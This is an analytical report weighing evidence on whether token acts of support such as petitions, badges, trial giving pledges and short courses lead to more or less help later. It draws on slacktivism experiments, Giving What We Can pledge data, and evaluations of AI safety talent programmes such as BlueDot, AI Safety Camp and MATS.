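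However, the public act did not reduce donations below the comparison group's level. Moussaoui and colleagues point out that the first and third studies found no significant difference between people who showed support publicly and people who did nothing. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but the results give no reason to think that wearing a poppy made anyone less generous. They suggest that a private act can increase later help and that a public one may not.

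It is uncertain whether private acts of support lead to more later help than public ones. The commitment explanation of escalation predicts that public acts lead to more, since stopping is more embarrassing after a public act. Moussaoui and colleagues describe an experiment by Lane and Dal Cin (2018) that fits this prediction. Participants shared a video about a social cause on Facebook, either publicly or anonymously. Public sharing increased willingness to volunteer, although Lane and Dal Cin had expected a decrease.

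No direct replication of the poppy study appears to have been published. The closest test is *The moral license of a click* (2023), by Nuri Kim, Hye Kyung Kim and their students in Singapore. It randomly assigned 193 participants to sign an online petition publicly, sign one privately or sign nothing. According to NTU's *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (2024), the student participants first ranked three causes: care for the elderly, mental health awareness and reducing plastic waste. Signers then signed a petition for their top cause, such as one supporting a charge for plastic bags. The researchers then asked everyone how much of their S$10 payment they would donate to that cause. Signers were half as likely to donate as people who hadn't signed.

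This is the clearest evidence of substitution in the research on slacktivism. The researchers assigned the petition at random, included a group that signed nothing, and asked for money for the same cause. But there were only about 64 students in each group, and they made both decisions in one session. Also, among students who pay close attention to the impression they make, signing publicly led to higher donation intentions than signing privately. This conflicts with the explanation based on looking good to others, because on Kristofferson's account a public signature should satisfy these students most.

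### Comparisons with people who did nothing

*Substitute or stepping stone?* (Schumann and Klein, 2015) also found that a token act reduced willingness to help, for a reason that has little to do with self-image. The researchers told Belgian students that their questionnaire answers matched the views of an environmental group, which the researchers had invented, and showed them its website. Half of the students then wrote a supportive comment for the site. Afterward, all the students read that some companies wanted to build a highway through a planned nature reserve, and rated how willing they were to represent the group at a panel discussion.

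In the first study, with 76 students, those who had written a comment averaged 4.08 on a seven-point scale, and those who hadn't averaged 4.78. In the second, with 59 students, the averages were 3.56 and 4.28. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation but only just reached statistical significance. If the true effect were that large, two studies of this size would both reach significance only about one time in four. The students also said what they would do about an imaginary event, and some may have found it easy to decline.

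Students who had written a comment felt less responsible for supporting the group offline (3.47 against 4.51). In the second study, those who commented cared less about contributing to the group's success, but they didn't feel noticeably better about themselves. Schumann and Klein conclude that the students saw the comment as a real contribution and thought the group needed them less. This differs from moral licensing, since someone can believe a campaign is going well without feeling that they have earned the right to do less.

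A third study, with 48 students, varied that belief directly. Everyone wrote a comment. The researchers told half of the students that their comment had secured the group's future and that the reserve could now go ahead because more citizens would support it, and told the other half that their comment wasn't enough. Students in the second half were more willing to join a demonstration (4.86 against 3.66) and about four times as likely to sign a paper petition lying on the desk. Because the study had no group that didn't comment, it can't show whether commenting reduced help overall. But it suggests that what organisers tell people after a token act affects what they do next. Some of the difference may be sensible, because a campaign that has nearly won needs fewer demonstrators.

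A larger experiment suggests that signing a petition leads to more help later. In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, Lee and Hsieh (2013) recruited Americans online soon after a gunman attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012. The White House website then had two petitions about assault rifles, one for a ban and one against. All 759 people in the analysis read the petition that matched their views, but Lee and Hsieh invited only some of them to sign it. Each person then decided how much of a possible $5 bonus to give to charity. For half of them, the charity campaigned on their side of the gun debate, and for the rest it promoted children's reading.

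| | Gave to the gun-related charity | Gave to the reading charity |
|---|---|---|
| Invited and signed | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Invited but declined | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| Everyone invited | 55.3% | 60.1% |
| Not invited | 46.5% | 58.6% |

People chose whether to sign, and those who feel strongly about guns are more likely both to sign and to donate. The gap of 16 percentage points between the first and last rows for the related charity may therefore not be an effect of signing. After Lee and Hsieh adjusted for the strength of people's attitudes, their past donations and several other characteristics, signers still had nearly double the odds of giving, but the adjustment can't remove differences that they didn't measure.

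The invitation was random, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The third row combines everyone invited, whether or not they signed. The gap shrinks to about nine points for the related charity, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 20, and to less than two for the unrelated one. Across both charities, and counting people who gave nothing, the average gift was $1.25 for people who were invited and $0.98 for those who weren't, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations.

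Signing may not explain all of this increase. Among people who gave something to the reading charity, those who had declined to sign gave more ($2.58) than those who were never invited to sign ($1.99), perhaps because they felt guilty. Donating also cost little, because only one person in ten would receive the $5. Signing was associated with stronger intentions to sign more petitions and write to the government, but not to protest or volunteer. For a campaign on AI risk, these results are mildly encouraging about whether supporters will take another small action, such as sending an email, but they provide very little evidence about whether supporters will change careers.

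The result can also depend on how researchers measure later help. Tortoise (2014), a student journal at Princeton, describes an experiment by Cornelissen in which some participants could click a button to support UNICEF. They later wrote fewer slogans for UNICEF than participants who had no button, but were no less likely to buy a chocolate bar the charity was selling.

### Wanting to help and wanting to look good

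Moussaoui and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results by changing people's motives directly, instead of making the act public or private. They expected token support to lead to more help when people wanted to do good, and less when they wanted to make a good impression. In three experiments on blood donation, participants imagined either helping an old person or trying to impress an interviewer. Some then performed a token act.

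| Participants and token act | Later help | After imagining helping | After imagining the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 people on a Swiss campus, accepting a badge | Volunteering for a campaign | Odds about four times as high | No clear effect |
| 145 people online, writing a slogan | Intention to give blood | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| 154 people on a Swiss campus, writing a slogan | Giving blood, by their own report | No clear effect | Odds about a tenth as high |

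The last row contains the only significant decrease. It is unusually relevant because it concerns a demanding act, giving blood at a real drive two weeks after participants wrote their slogans. But few people gave blood, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 99% to a 7% reduction in the odds. The same participants' stated likelihood of giving blood, measured just after they wrote their slogans, was not clearly lower.

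Pooling the three experiments gives an effect of 0.31 in favour of later help when people had imagined helping, and 0.26 against it when they had imagined the interview. Both confidence intervals include zero. Moussaoui and colleagues call the results undetermined, meaning that the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter.

The stories may not have changed people's motives much, either. In the online experiment, people who had imagined the interview scored no higher on wanting to make a good impression than those who had imagined helping. Their reported average was lower (3.17 against 3.43), the opposite of the intended effect, although the difference could easily be due to chance. In the two campus experiments, the assistant who approached people knew both the hypothesis and which group each person was in, so she could have unintentionally influenced their answers.

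In the first experiment, 68% of the people who had accepted a badge said a week later that they had never worn it, and another 10% didn't remember receiving one. The odds of volunteering still quadrupled in the group that imagined helping. If the badge caused this increase, accepting it must have mattered more than displaying it.

### A million members and $90,776

Records from a real campaign avoid the artificiality of these experiments. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) studied the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group opposing the mass killings in western Sudan. Members could donate through the page and invite others. By January 2010, after 989 days, the group had 1,174,612 members and had raised $90,776, or less than eight cents per member.

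Lewis and colleagues calculated participation rates only for the 1,085,463 people who joined in the first 689 days, so that everyone counted had time to act. Of these, 99.76% never donated through the page and 72.19% never recruited anyone. About 2,600 people gave money, nearly all of them once. Removing the most influential 1% of members, along with everyone they had recruited directly or indirectly, would eliminate 63% of the membership and 47% of the money.

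Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". They note that mail appeals typically get donations from 2% to 8% of recipients, and that the wider Save Darfur campaign raised over $1 million by post in the 2008 financial year. But charities choose whom to write to and usually ask for money in the letter, while many people joined the Facebook group because a friend invited them. Joining is so easy that people with only a slight interest do it, so one would expect a low donation rate.

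The records can't show whether joining reduced anyone's help, because nobody knows how many members would have donated without the group. They also omit donations by post and anything members did in person, so some of the 99.76% who never donated on Facebook may still have been generous supporters.

Selection is also visible within the group. People who joined without an invitation had 258% higher odds of donating than people whom another member recruited, presumably because they already cared more about Darfur. People whose recruiter had donated were also much more likely to donate, but this could be because generous people have generous friends.

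Surveys have the same weakness. Lee and Hsieh cite a survey of 2,000 Americans in which people who took part in slacktivism were twice as likely as others to volunteer. Neither that survey, which fits escalation, nor the Darfur records, which fit substitution, can show that token support caused any change in later help. The experiments can, at least where researchers randomly chose who would have the chance to show support.

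### Green habits and support for green policy

Environmental psychologists have done more studies on a similar question. They use the term "spillover" for the effect of one green act, such as recycling, on another. Some worry more about policy than personal habits, because a person who recycles carefully may decide they have done their share and oppose a carbon tax. This matters for AI too, since many campaigns on AI risk aim more for new laws than for volunteers.

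*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of attempts to encourage one green behaviour and analysed three outcomes separately.

| Outcome after encouraging a first green act | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Intention to do another | 0.17 |
| Actually doing another | −0.03 |
| Support for environmental policy | −0.01 |

On average, green habits barely affect support for policy, and people who intend to do more don't seem to do more. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask about people's plans at the end of an AI safety course, and with experiments such as Schumann and Klein's that mostly measure willingness.

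Maki and colleagues also found that a first act was most likely to encourage a second when the two were similar and when the researchers had appealed to people's own reasons for acting. *Moderating spillover* (2021) reports a similar result for climate policy. Some people may reject a policy because they feel they are already doing something, but people who reflected on how their green habits related to their values or identity became more supportive, even of a carbon tax that would cost them money. This agrees with the study in which value alignment closed the gap between public and private support. It suggests that asking signers why they care about AI risk might do more good than congratulating them for signing.

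### Signatures, certificates and emails about AI

Token acts in AI safety have different audiences. A name on the superintelligence statement is public, but it is one of more than 70,000, and few people will look for it. Friends and colleagues will see a profile badge or a certificate posted online. A form email to a legislator usually reaches only the legislator's office, and Good Authority gives writing to a member of Congress as an example of private support. If Kristofferson and colleagues are right, campaigners should expect more later help from people who send the email than from people who display the badge, but Lane and Dal Cin's result suggests the reverse.

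A badge also stays visible longer than a signature. Moussaoui and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that slacktivism should be weaker when a new person makes the second request, unless the first act is still visible. Someone with an AI safety badge on their profile has already made a good impression on everyone who contacts them through that profile.

Course certificates also give people a career motive for showing support publicly. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a study by Hui and others in which employees who thought that helping colleagues would earn them a promotion helped more before they were promoted and cut back afterward. Someone who posts a certificate mainly to get a job in AI may behave the same way, though none of the experiments on slacktivism tested an act as demanding as a 30-hour course.

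Even among easy acts, results from one may not apply to another. When Schumann and Klein surveyed 620 Greenpeace supporters, they found that people who often "liked" or shared posts tended to do other similar things, while signing petitions and donating online each formed a separate pattern. They argue that a petition both expresses support and gives campaigners something to use with decision-makers. An open letter on AI does both, so the Singapore and White House petitions are probably better guides to it than the Darfur group, though the results of those two experiments conflict.

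When employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown, some signed by name and 267 signed anonymously. Comparing how much the two groups helped later would be weak evidence about the effect of public support, because the groups probably differed in other ways too, such as how much they had to lose.

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of the people who signed the 2023 statements on AI risk or the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Advocacy groups also don't seem to publish how many people go from a first email to volunteering. If the 71,390 signers of the superintelligence statement donated at the Darfur rate, about 170 would give money, and some of those would have donated anyway.

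## Whether small gifts and trial pledges lead to lasting giving

Nearly everyone who donated through the Save Darfur page did so only once. Giving What We Can (GWWC), an organisation that promotes donations to charities it considers highly effective, wants people to keep giving for decades. It offers a small commitment and a large one, and publishes data on what people do after choosing each. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) includes AI safety among the causes GWWC's donors support, so these data are more relevant to AI safety than most of the experiments, although they cover donations, not work.

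### A tenth for life or a trial

People who take the 10% Pledge publicly promise to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retire, to the organisations they think will do the most good with it. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* suggests a Trial Pledge for anyone who isn't ready for that. Trial pledgers choose a percentage and a period between six months and five years. Only 22 people have taken the Further Pledge, which means giving away everything above a living allowance.

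According to Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers*, 11,588 people have pledged to give at least 10% of their income for life. Another 1,853 are partway through a trial pledge, which requires at least 1% of income, and 5,726 have completed one.

Giving a tenth of one's income is serious effort, but promising to do so takes only a few minutes. A trial pledge can be token or serious. On a salary of $50,000, giving 1% for six months comes to $250, while giving 10% for five years comes to $25,000. The average completed trial brought in about $2,200 in recorded donations. GWWC's figures on how many people go from a trial to the 10% Pledge combine small and large trials.

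### How many people move up

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, looked at 4,892 trials that began between 2014 and 2023 and ended before 2025. In 490 of them (10%), the person had an active 10% Pledge at the time of the evaluation. In 352 (7.2% of all trials), the person had signed it within a year of the trial ending. The share ranged from 7% to 12% depending on the year the trial began. Some people took several trials, so the share of people who moved up to the 10% Pledge is probably a little higher than the share of trials. But a pledge counts as active unless it has been cancelled, so some of these people may have stopped giving.

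Most 10% pledgers never took a trial. Giving What We Can's data tables list 9,304 new 10% Pledges between 2014 and 2024, so the 490 pledgers who did take a trial make up about one in 19.

Whitfield also estimates how much money each pledge produces for highly effective charities that they wouldn't have received without GWWC. The figure is $15,446 for a 10% Pledge. For a trial, it is

$637 + (10% × $15,446) ≈ $2,185

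where the $637 comes from donations during the trial and the rest from the chance that the person moves up. About 70% of a trial's estimated value therefore depends on what happens after it ends. More than 90% of the value of all GWWC's pledges comes from the 10% Pledge, and one reader of the evaluation asked whether GWWC had considered dropping the trial. It hadn't, because it thinks the trial's main value is in leading people to the larger pledge.

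### Why the 10% figure fits all three views

The trial may have got people used to giving, leading some of the 490 to a lifetime pledge they would never otherwise have considered (escalation). Or the same people might have signed the 10% Pledge anyway (selection). The reader who asked about dropping the trial also raised this second possibility, and suggested that the trial might only have delayed them.

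A trial pledge could substitute for a 10% Pledge in two ways. A trial pledger may feel after a year that they have done their share. Or the trial may attract people who would have signed the 10% Pledge that day if GWWC had offered nothing smaller. Nine in ten trials don't lead to an active 10% Pledge, so both could be common.

The table shows what would follow from different assumptions about 1,000 trials, using Whitfield's values. In every row, 100 people move up.

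| Would have taken the 10% Pledge if there were no trial | Value without the trial | Value with the trial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.8 million | $2.2 million | $1.4 million gained |
| 100 | $1.5 million | $2.2 million | $0.6 million gained |
| 200 | $3.1 million | $2.2 million | $0.9 million lost |

The trial breaks even when about 14% of trial pledgers would otherwise have taken the larger pledge. That isn't a high share for people already on a website about giving away a tenth of their income. The calculation leaves out anything trial pledgers give afterwards if they don't take the larger pledge, so Whitfield thinks it understates the value of a trial.

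Heger and Slonim found that giving once made people 66% to 200% more likely to give again. As a rough estimate, if a trial had an effect of that size on taking the 10% Pledge, between 33 and 60 of every 100 people who moved up would have signed anyway, and the rest would have signed because of the trial. But going from 1% for a year to 10% for life is much harder than repeating a gift, and their experiment didn't offer a larger commitment that the small gift could have replaced.

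The yearly totals don't settle the question either. New trials and new 10% Pledges tend to rise and fall together, whereas one might expect them to move in opposite directions if trials mostly drew people away from the 10% Pledge. Between 2022 and 2023, new trials fell from 978 to 481 and new 10% Pledges from 1,520 to 584, and both rose in 2024. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, new trials grew by 43% in 2025 and new 10% Pledges by 24%. However, public interest in effective giving and GWWC's own outreach affect both numbers, and could easily hide many people switching from one pledge to the other.

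### How long pledgers keep giving

A lifetime pledge is only worth much if people keep it. Whitfield fitted a curve to the share of 10% pledgers who record any donation with GWWC in a given year:

*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × (1 − 0.48)^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years since signing. The share starts at 59.4%, and the gap between it and a floor of 27.8% shrinks by 48% each year.

| Years since signing | Share recording a donation |
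|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 29% |

About four in ten people who sign the 10% Pledge record no donations in the first year, so signing may have been a token act for many of them. Those who do record donations give about $8,500 a year on average, and this amount hardly changes over time for recent pledgers.

Pledgers who don't record donations may still be giving. GWWC encourages them to report their donations but doesn't require it. *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge* explains that the promise covers a tenth of lifetime income, so a pledger can skip a year and make up for it later. Still, when Whitfield's team surveyed pledgers who don't record donations, they found no clear sign that most were giving. GWWC says it has weak evidence that many of these pledgers aren't keeping the pledge, and even weaker evidence that many are. People who stop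 giving seem to do so without resigning, since only 103 of the 10% Pledges ended in 2023 and 2024.

Whitfield estimates that the average 10% pledger will donate about $100,000 before retiring. Before discounting for time, about 94% of the recorded part comes from the roughly 28% of pledgers who he assumes will still be giving each year until they are 65, but the data cover only about ten years. Some of the recorded donations may also never have been made, because people set up recurring entries and then stop paying. A preliminary check suggested that correcting for this could cut the recorded total by a fifth or more, although some of the difference should reappear in GWWC's allowance for unrecorded gifts.

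GWWC's surveys also give some support to the selection view. Based on pledgers' own answers, Whitfield estimates that only 33% of pledge donations happened because of GWWC and that the rest would have been given anyway. Pledgers can't know what they would have done without GWWC, and some may overstate its influence because GWWC is asking.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) found another sign of selection in its external evaluation of GWWC. People who took the 10% Pledge in earlier years give more than those who took it later, which CEARCH attributes to the most committed people joining first. Among trial pledgers, later joiners give more, perhaps because incomes have risen. CEARCH also found that 10% pledgers' average giving stays about the same from year to year, whereas Whitfield's later analysis shows it falling as people drop out.

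In its newest figures, Giving What We Can thinks that 10% pledgers drop out faster than it had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time, so it still values a pledge at about $15,000. It has more than doubled its estimate for a trial pledge, to $5,000, because people who move from a trial to the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average 10% pledger.

If the other inputs are about the same as before, a 10% Pledge that follows a trial must be worth about $44,000, nearly three times the average. That makes the trial look like good training for lifelong giving. Whitfield suggested this in the previous evaluation, reasoning that people who have done a trial have practised giving regularly and know what they are agreeing to.

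But a trial would produce the same pattern if it only filtered out people who would have quit anyway. Suppose 30 out of 100 people would still be giving after five years whichever pledge they started with. If all 100 sign the 10% Pledge immediately, 30% of pledgers last five years. If they all take a trial first, 60 may lose interest before it ends. The other 40 then sign the 10% Pledge, and 30 of them, or 75%, last five years. The trial raises the retention rate among pledgers, but there are 30 long-term donors either way.

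The $5,000 estimate may credit the trial with every 10% Pledge that followed it, as Whitfield's earlier best guess did. If it does, and if those people would all have signed anyway and been just as loyal, the trial adds only the $600 or so that people give while it lasts. Their loyalty makes the trial more valuable only if the trial caused that loyalty or led them to sign.

In a discussion of the 2023–2024 evaluation, Giving What We Can made a rough guess that the trial caused between 5% and 20% of the 10% Pledge's recent impact. The newer figures fit this. If about 5% of 10% pledgers began with a trial and each is worth three times the average, they account for about 15% of the value. If half of them would have signed and stayed anyway, the trial's share is about 7%.

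### A test of the pledge page

A randomised test could show whether a small option draws people away from a large one, and GWWC came close to running one in 2021. EA Market Testing's *Pledge page (options trial)* reports that from April to July that year, visitors to GWWC's pledge page saw one of three layouts at random. The trial pledge, then called Try Giving, was a commitment to give 1% of income.

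| Layout | Visits | Clicked any pledge button |
|---|---|---|
| Three boxes, with the 10% Pledge highlighted in the centre | 2,588 | 2.20% |
| Three boxes, with the 1% trial highlighted in the centre | 2,686 | 1.71% |
| One box for the 10% Pledge, with the others as bullet points below | 2,718 | 2.69% |

Making the smaller and larger alternatives less prominent raised clicks by about 20% compared with the original layout, and putting the trial pledge in the centre lowered them by about as much. The write-up suggests that too many choices make people indecisive, or that 10% looks like more than anyone needs to give when 1% is in the middle of the page. Most visitors probably came to take the 10% Pledge, since GWWC promotes it most, and a prominent alternative may have made them put off the decision.

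The percentages represent only about 57, 46 and 73 clicks. The gap between the original and the best layout could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst layouts is more convincing, because one that large would arise by chance only about one time in 70. But it is the largest of the three possible gaps, and the software counted visits, so some people may appear more than once.

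The test also recorded only whether visitors clicked a button, not which one they clicked or whether they went on to complete a pledge or give anything. Whitfield estimates that a 10% Pledge is worth about seven trials, so the layout with the fewest clicks could still have raised the most money if enough of those clicks were for the 10% Pledge. It could also have done worse than its click count suggests if a larger share of its clicks were for the highlighted trial. At most, the test is weak evidence that a prominent small option can put people off committing at all, which is a different problem from feeling excused after a good deed.

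The bullet-point layout also made the Further Pledge less prominent. Some of the layout's advantage may therefore have come from drawing less attention to a more demanding option, which could make giving a tenth look unimpressive.

### Whether a pledge should expire

So far, the trial pledge has counted as a success mainly when it leads to a 10% Pledge. Some people think this undervalues it, and that GWWC should offer a time-limited pledge as a worthy commitment in its own right, perhaps under a new name and renewed every year.

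The case for trial pledges is that a pledge works by settling the decision to give in advance, making giving part of a person's identity and letting other people know what to expect, none of which requires a lifelong promise. Similarly, people train for a marathon because they have signed up for it, without committing to run one every year.

An expiring pledge also lets people change their minds. The median person who took the 10% Pledge in 2023 or 2024 was 27, and someone that age may not know what they should do with their money at 60. Renewing a pledge would give them a regular reason to reconsider. Supporters expect a more attractive short pledge to bring in many people who find the current trial too tentative and the 10% Pledge too rigid. They also expect more people to keep the 10% Pledge if only those who want a permanent commitment take it. They accept that some people who would have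 stayed for life would leave early, but think the gains would be larger.

Supporters of permanent pledges usually reply that permanence is useful because people change. The EA Forum's *Donation pledge*, a topic page on a discussion site about doing good effectively, says a pledge may protect people from "value drift", the gradual loss of their values. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares a pledge to marriage, in which people plan around a promise and arrange their lives to make backing out hard. Supporters of time-limited pledges answer that spouses depend on each other, whereas no charity plans around a single pledger.

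The 10% Pledge is also fairly flexible. It isn't legally binding, people can resign from it if their circumstances change, and they can switch charities whenever they like. Someone who changes their mind about AI safety could give to malaria charities instead and still keep their pledge.

Defaults may matter more than the wording. A 10% pledge continues by default, while an annual pledge ends unless the donor renews it. Another organisation, One for the World, also relies on inertia. It asks students and young professionals for as little as 1% of their income, lets them sign up before they start earning, and then collects the money automatically every month. A small commitment can last a long time if keeping it takes no effort, though these donors may also have little reason to consider giving more.

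In Whitfield's model, the average person who takes the lifetime 10% pledge records donations in about ten of the 35 years before retirement. An annual 10% pledge would roughly match that if everyone who took it gave in the first year and about 91% of the remaining pledgers renewed each year after that. If the annual pledge attracted twice as many people, 81% would be enough. GWWC has presented its short pledge as a trial, so we can't tell from its data how many people would renew a pledge they saw as complete in itself.

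## Whether AI safety courses and fellowships add people to the field

Giving What We Can's records show whether a trial pledger later signs the larger pledge. To measure how many people they add to the field, AI safety programmes have to find out where their graduates work, often years later, and estimate how many would have ended up there anyway. Few programmes have tried, and the resulting estimates are far lower than the reported totals of graduates working in the field.

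### BlueDot's 2022 course

In 2022, 450 people applied to BlueDot Impact's course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. BlueDot offered places to 342 of them and spent about £440 per student. In a 2024 follow-up, it estimated that only 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. Two years later, a survey and a search of LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs found 123 working on it more or less full time.

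That is a rise of 105 people, but BlueDot doesn't credit all of them to the course. It found from their application forms that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had intended to do something else or hadn't planned a career at all. BlueDot thinks most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion counts all 20. It says the course helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner and do them better.

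By BlueDot's count, about 103 of the 123 would have been in the field anyway. The forum version of the follow-up, *2022 AI alignment course*, leads with a rise from 5% to 37% (123 out of 342 is closer to 36%), and a summary posted with it presents that rise as proof that the course works. The course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 people and £7,500 for each of the 20 who would not otherwise have been in the field.

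The figure of 20 is based on the assumption that people with no interest in an AI safety career in January 2022 would not have become interested by 2024 without the course. But *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Some of the newcomers had presumably never considered such a career in 2022 and entered the field without taking a course, and some of BlueDot's 20 might have done the same.

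The figure could also be too low, because many people make tentative career plans and then drop them. If a fifth of the 85 would have dropped theirs without the course, the course added another 17 people to the field.

However, BlueDot looked only for people the course had brought into the field. Of the 342 participants, 219 were not working in AI safety in 2024. If the course had discouraged 20 of them who would otherwise have entered the field, its net effect would be zero. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 219 had planned a career in AI safety when they applied. It also had no reliable record of who did the reading or attended the sessions in 2022, so some of the 342, including some of the 123 who were working in AI safety, may hardly have taken the course. It didn't report what became of the 108 applicants who weren't offered places, although it could have looked up their careers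 in the same way.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which published it in January 2024. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps.

Of these, 21 had published on AI after the camp but not before it, excluding their camp project and any follow-up to it. Holton and Yagudin then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related subject. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%.

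| | BlueDot's 2022 course | Three AI Safety Camps |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | 342 | 101 |
| Entered the field, or began publishing on AI | 105 (31%) | 21 (21%) |
| Plausibly because of the programme | 20 (6%) | 8 (8%) |

The percentages in the last row are close, but they depend on much the same guess, that the people who weren't excluded would not have entered the field on their own. BlueDot excluded people who already had plans, and Holton and Yagudin excluded people who already had experience. At the camp, this could easily miscount people in either direction. It would leave out a machine learning researcher who turned to safety because of the camp, but count a student who had always meant to do safety research and hadn't published yet.

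Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 people replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. Four out of 24 is 17%, but if the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the share falls to 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

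The cost of each new researcher depends heavily on which rate is right. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, a rate of 5% to 10% puts the cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin prefer the middle of that range, $12,000 to $30,000, which is less than the roughly $53,000 that one AI safety fund was paying people for a year of training. At 1.6%, the cost would be about $38,000 to $190,000.

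Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the assessment cites one of them as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton, who did the investigation, was independent of the camp. He had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, but he found several clear cases. However, he and Yagudin explicitly assume that the camp has no negative effects on participants, so their method could not have detected substitution.

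### What MATS alumni report

MATS is longer and far more selective than either of these programmes. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, most of them in organisations and the rest independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. More recently, MATS has advertised that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

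In the survey, 78% of alumni said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. One in ten said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one in ten chance. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which takes much less work than a conference paper.

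Thirty per cent of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend, which in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. Their answer shows how much they wanted to attend, not what they would have done if MATS had turned them down. Sceptics take it as a sign that MATS selects people who would probably have found a way into the field anyway, since they were prepared to do months of unpaid research. That may be so, but people might also be willing to work unpaid because they see no other way in.

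Kidd says that such people would otherwise probably apply for a grant, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that someone there mentors them. He says many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find anything better than MATS. If he is right, the programme could make a large difference even to highly committed people.

MATS was still preparing an updated impact analysis in 2026. The unsigned website about MATS admissions has figures from a later alumni survey, which had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. The site treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. Its employment figures don't look reliable enough to use even as an upper bound. The table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also puts at least half of every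 cohort, and usually far more, at frontier AI labs.

Alumni's accounts of how MATS helped them are more informative. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more useful to any employer. A stronger CV or a reference does less for the field, because it mainly helps one candidate beat another, and the field gains nobody if the other candidate was just as good.

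Several programmes may also claim the same success. An alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who added up their claims would count Apollo twice. Anyone who takes a BlueDot course, attends a camp and then joins MATS would also be counted more than once.

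### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

Public evidence was thin in 2026 across 17 AI safety talent programmes, including BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, MATS, ARENA (a technical bootcamp) and the Anthropic Fellows programme. The first three have at least published estimates that others can criticise.

| What the programmes had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
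| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Funders have put at least $70 million into AI safety courses and fellowships. Most of these programmes reject far more people than they accept and keep the application scores, so they could follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place. When programmes do report what participants would have done otherwise, they rely on the participants' own answers.

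Some of the most impressive figures are the least explained. BlueDot advertises that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, which prepares people for policy careers, reports the same for 58 out of 83 alumni in an appeal for donations. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. That is a real output, but it doesn't show what the fellows did afterwards or would have done otherwise.

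AI Safety Camp is one of the least-funded programmes and the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It may have done so because it had trouble raising money and needed to persuade donors, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. Defenders of MATS point out that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has evaluated it in detail without publishing the results, and that few outsiders know enough about AI safety to do better. Critics answer that a grantmaker chooses the best of the grants on offer, which doesn't measure what a programme changed, and that an unpublished evaluation can't help anyone else improve.

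ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential bootcamps in Europe, responded to criticism of this kind by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who didn't answer, a full cost per outcome, and measures of success that ML4Good chose before sending the survey. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

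### What a headcount leaves out

People who run these programmes object that adding people is only one of their aims. MATS says it mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers quickly, including people who would have got there later anyway. If a programme brings 100 people into the field six months early, the field gains 50 years of work, as much as from five extra people who each stay for ten years. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years think early work is especially valuable.

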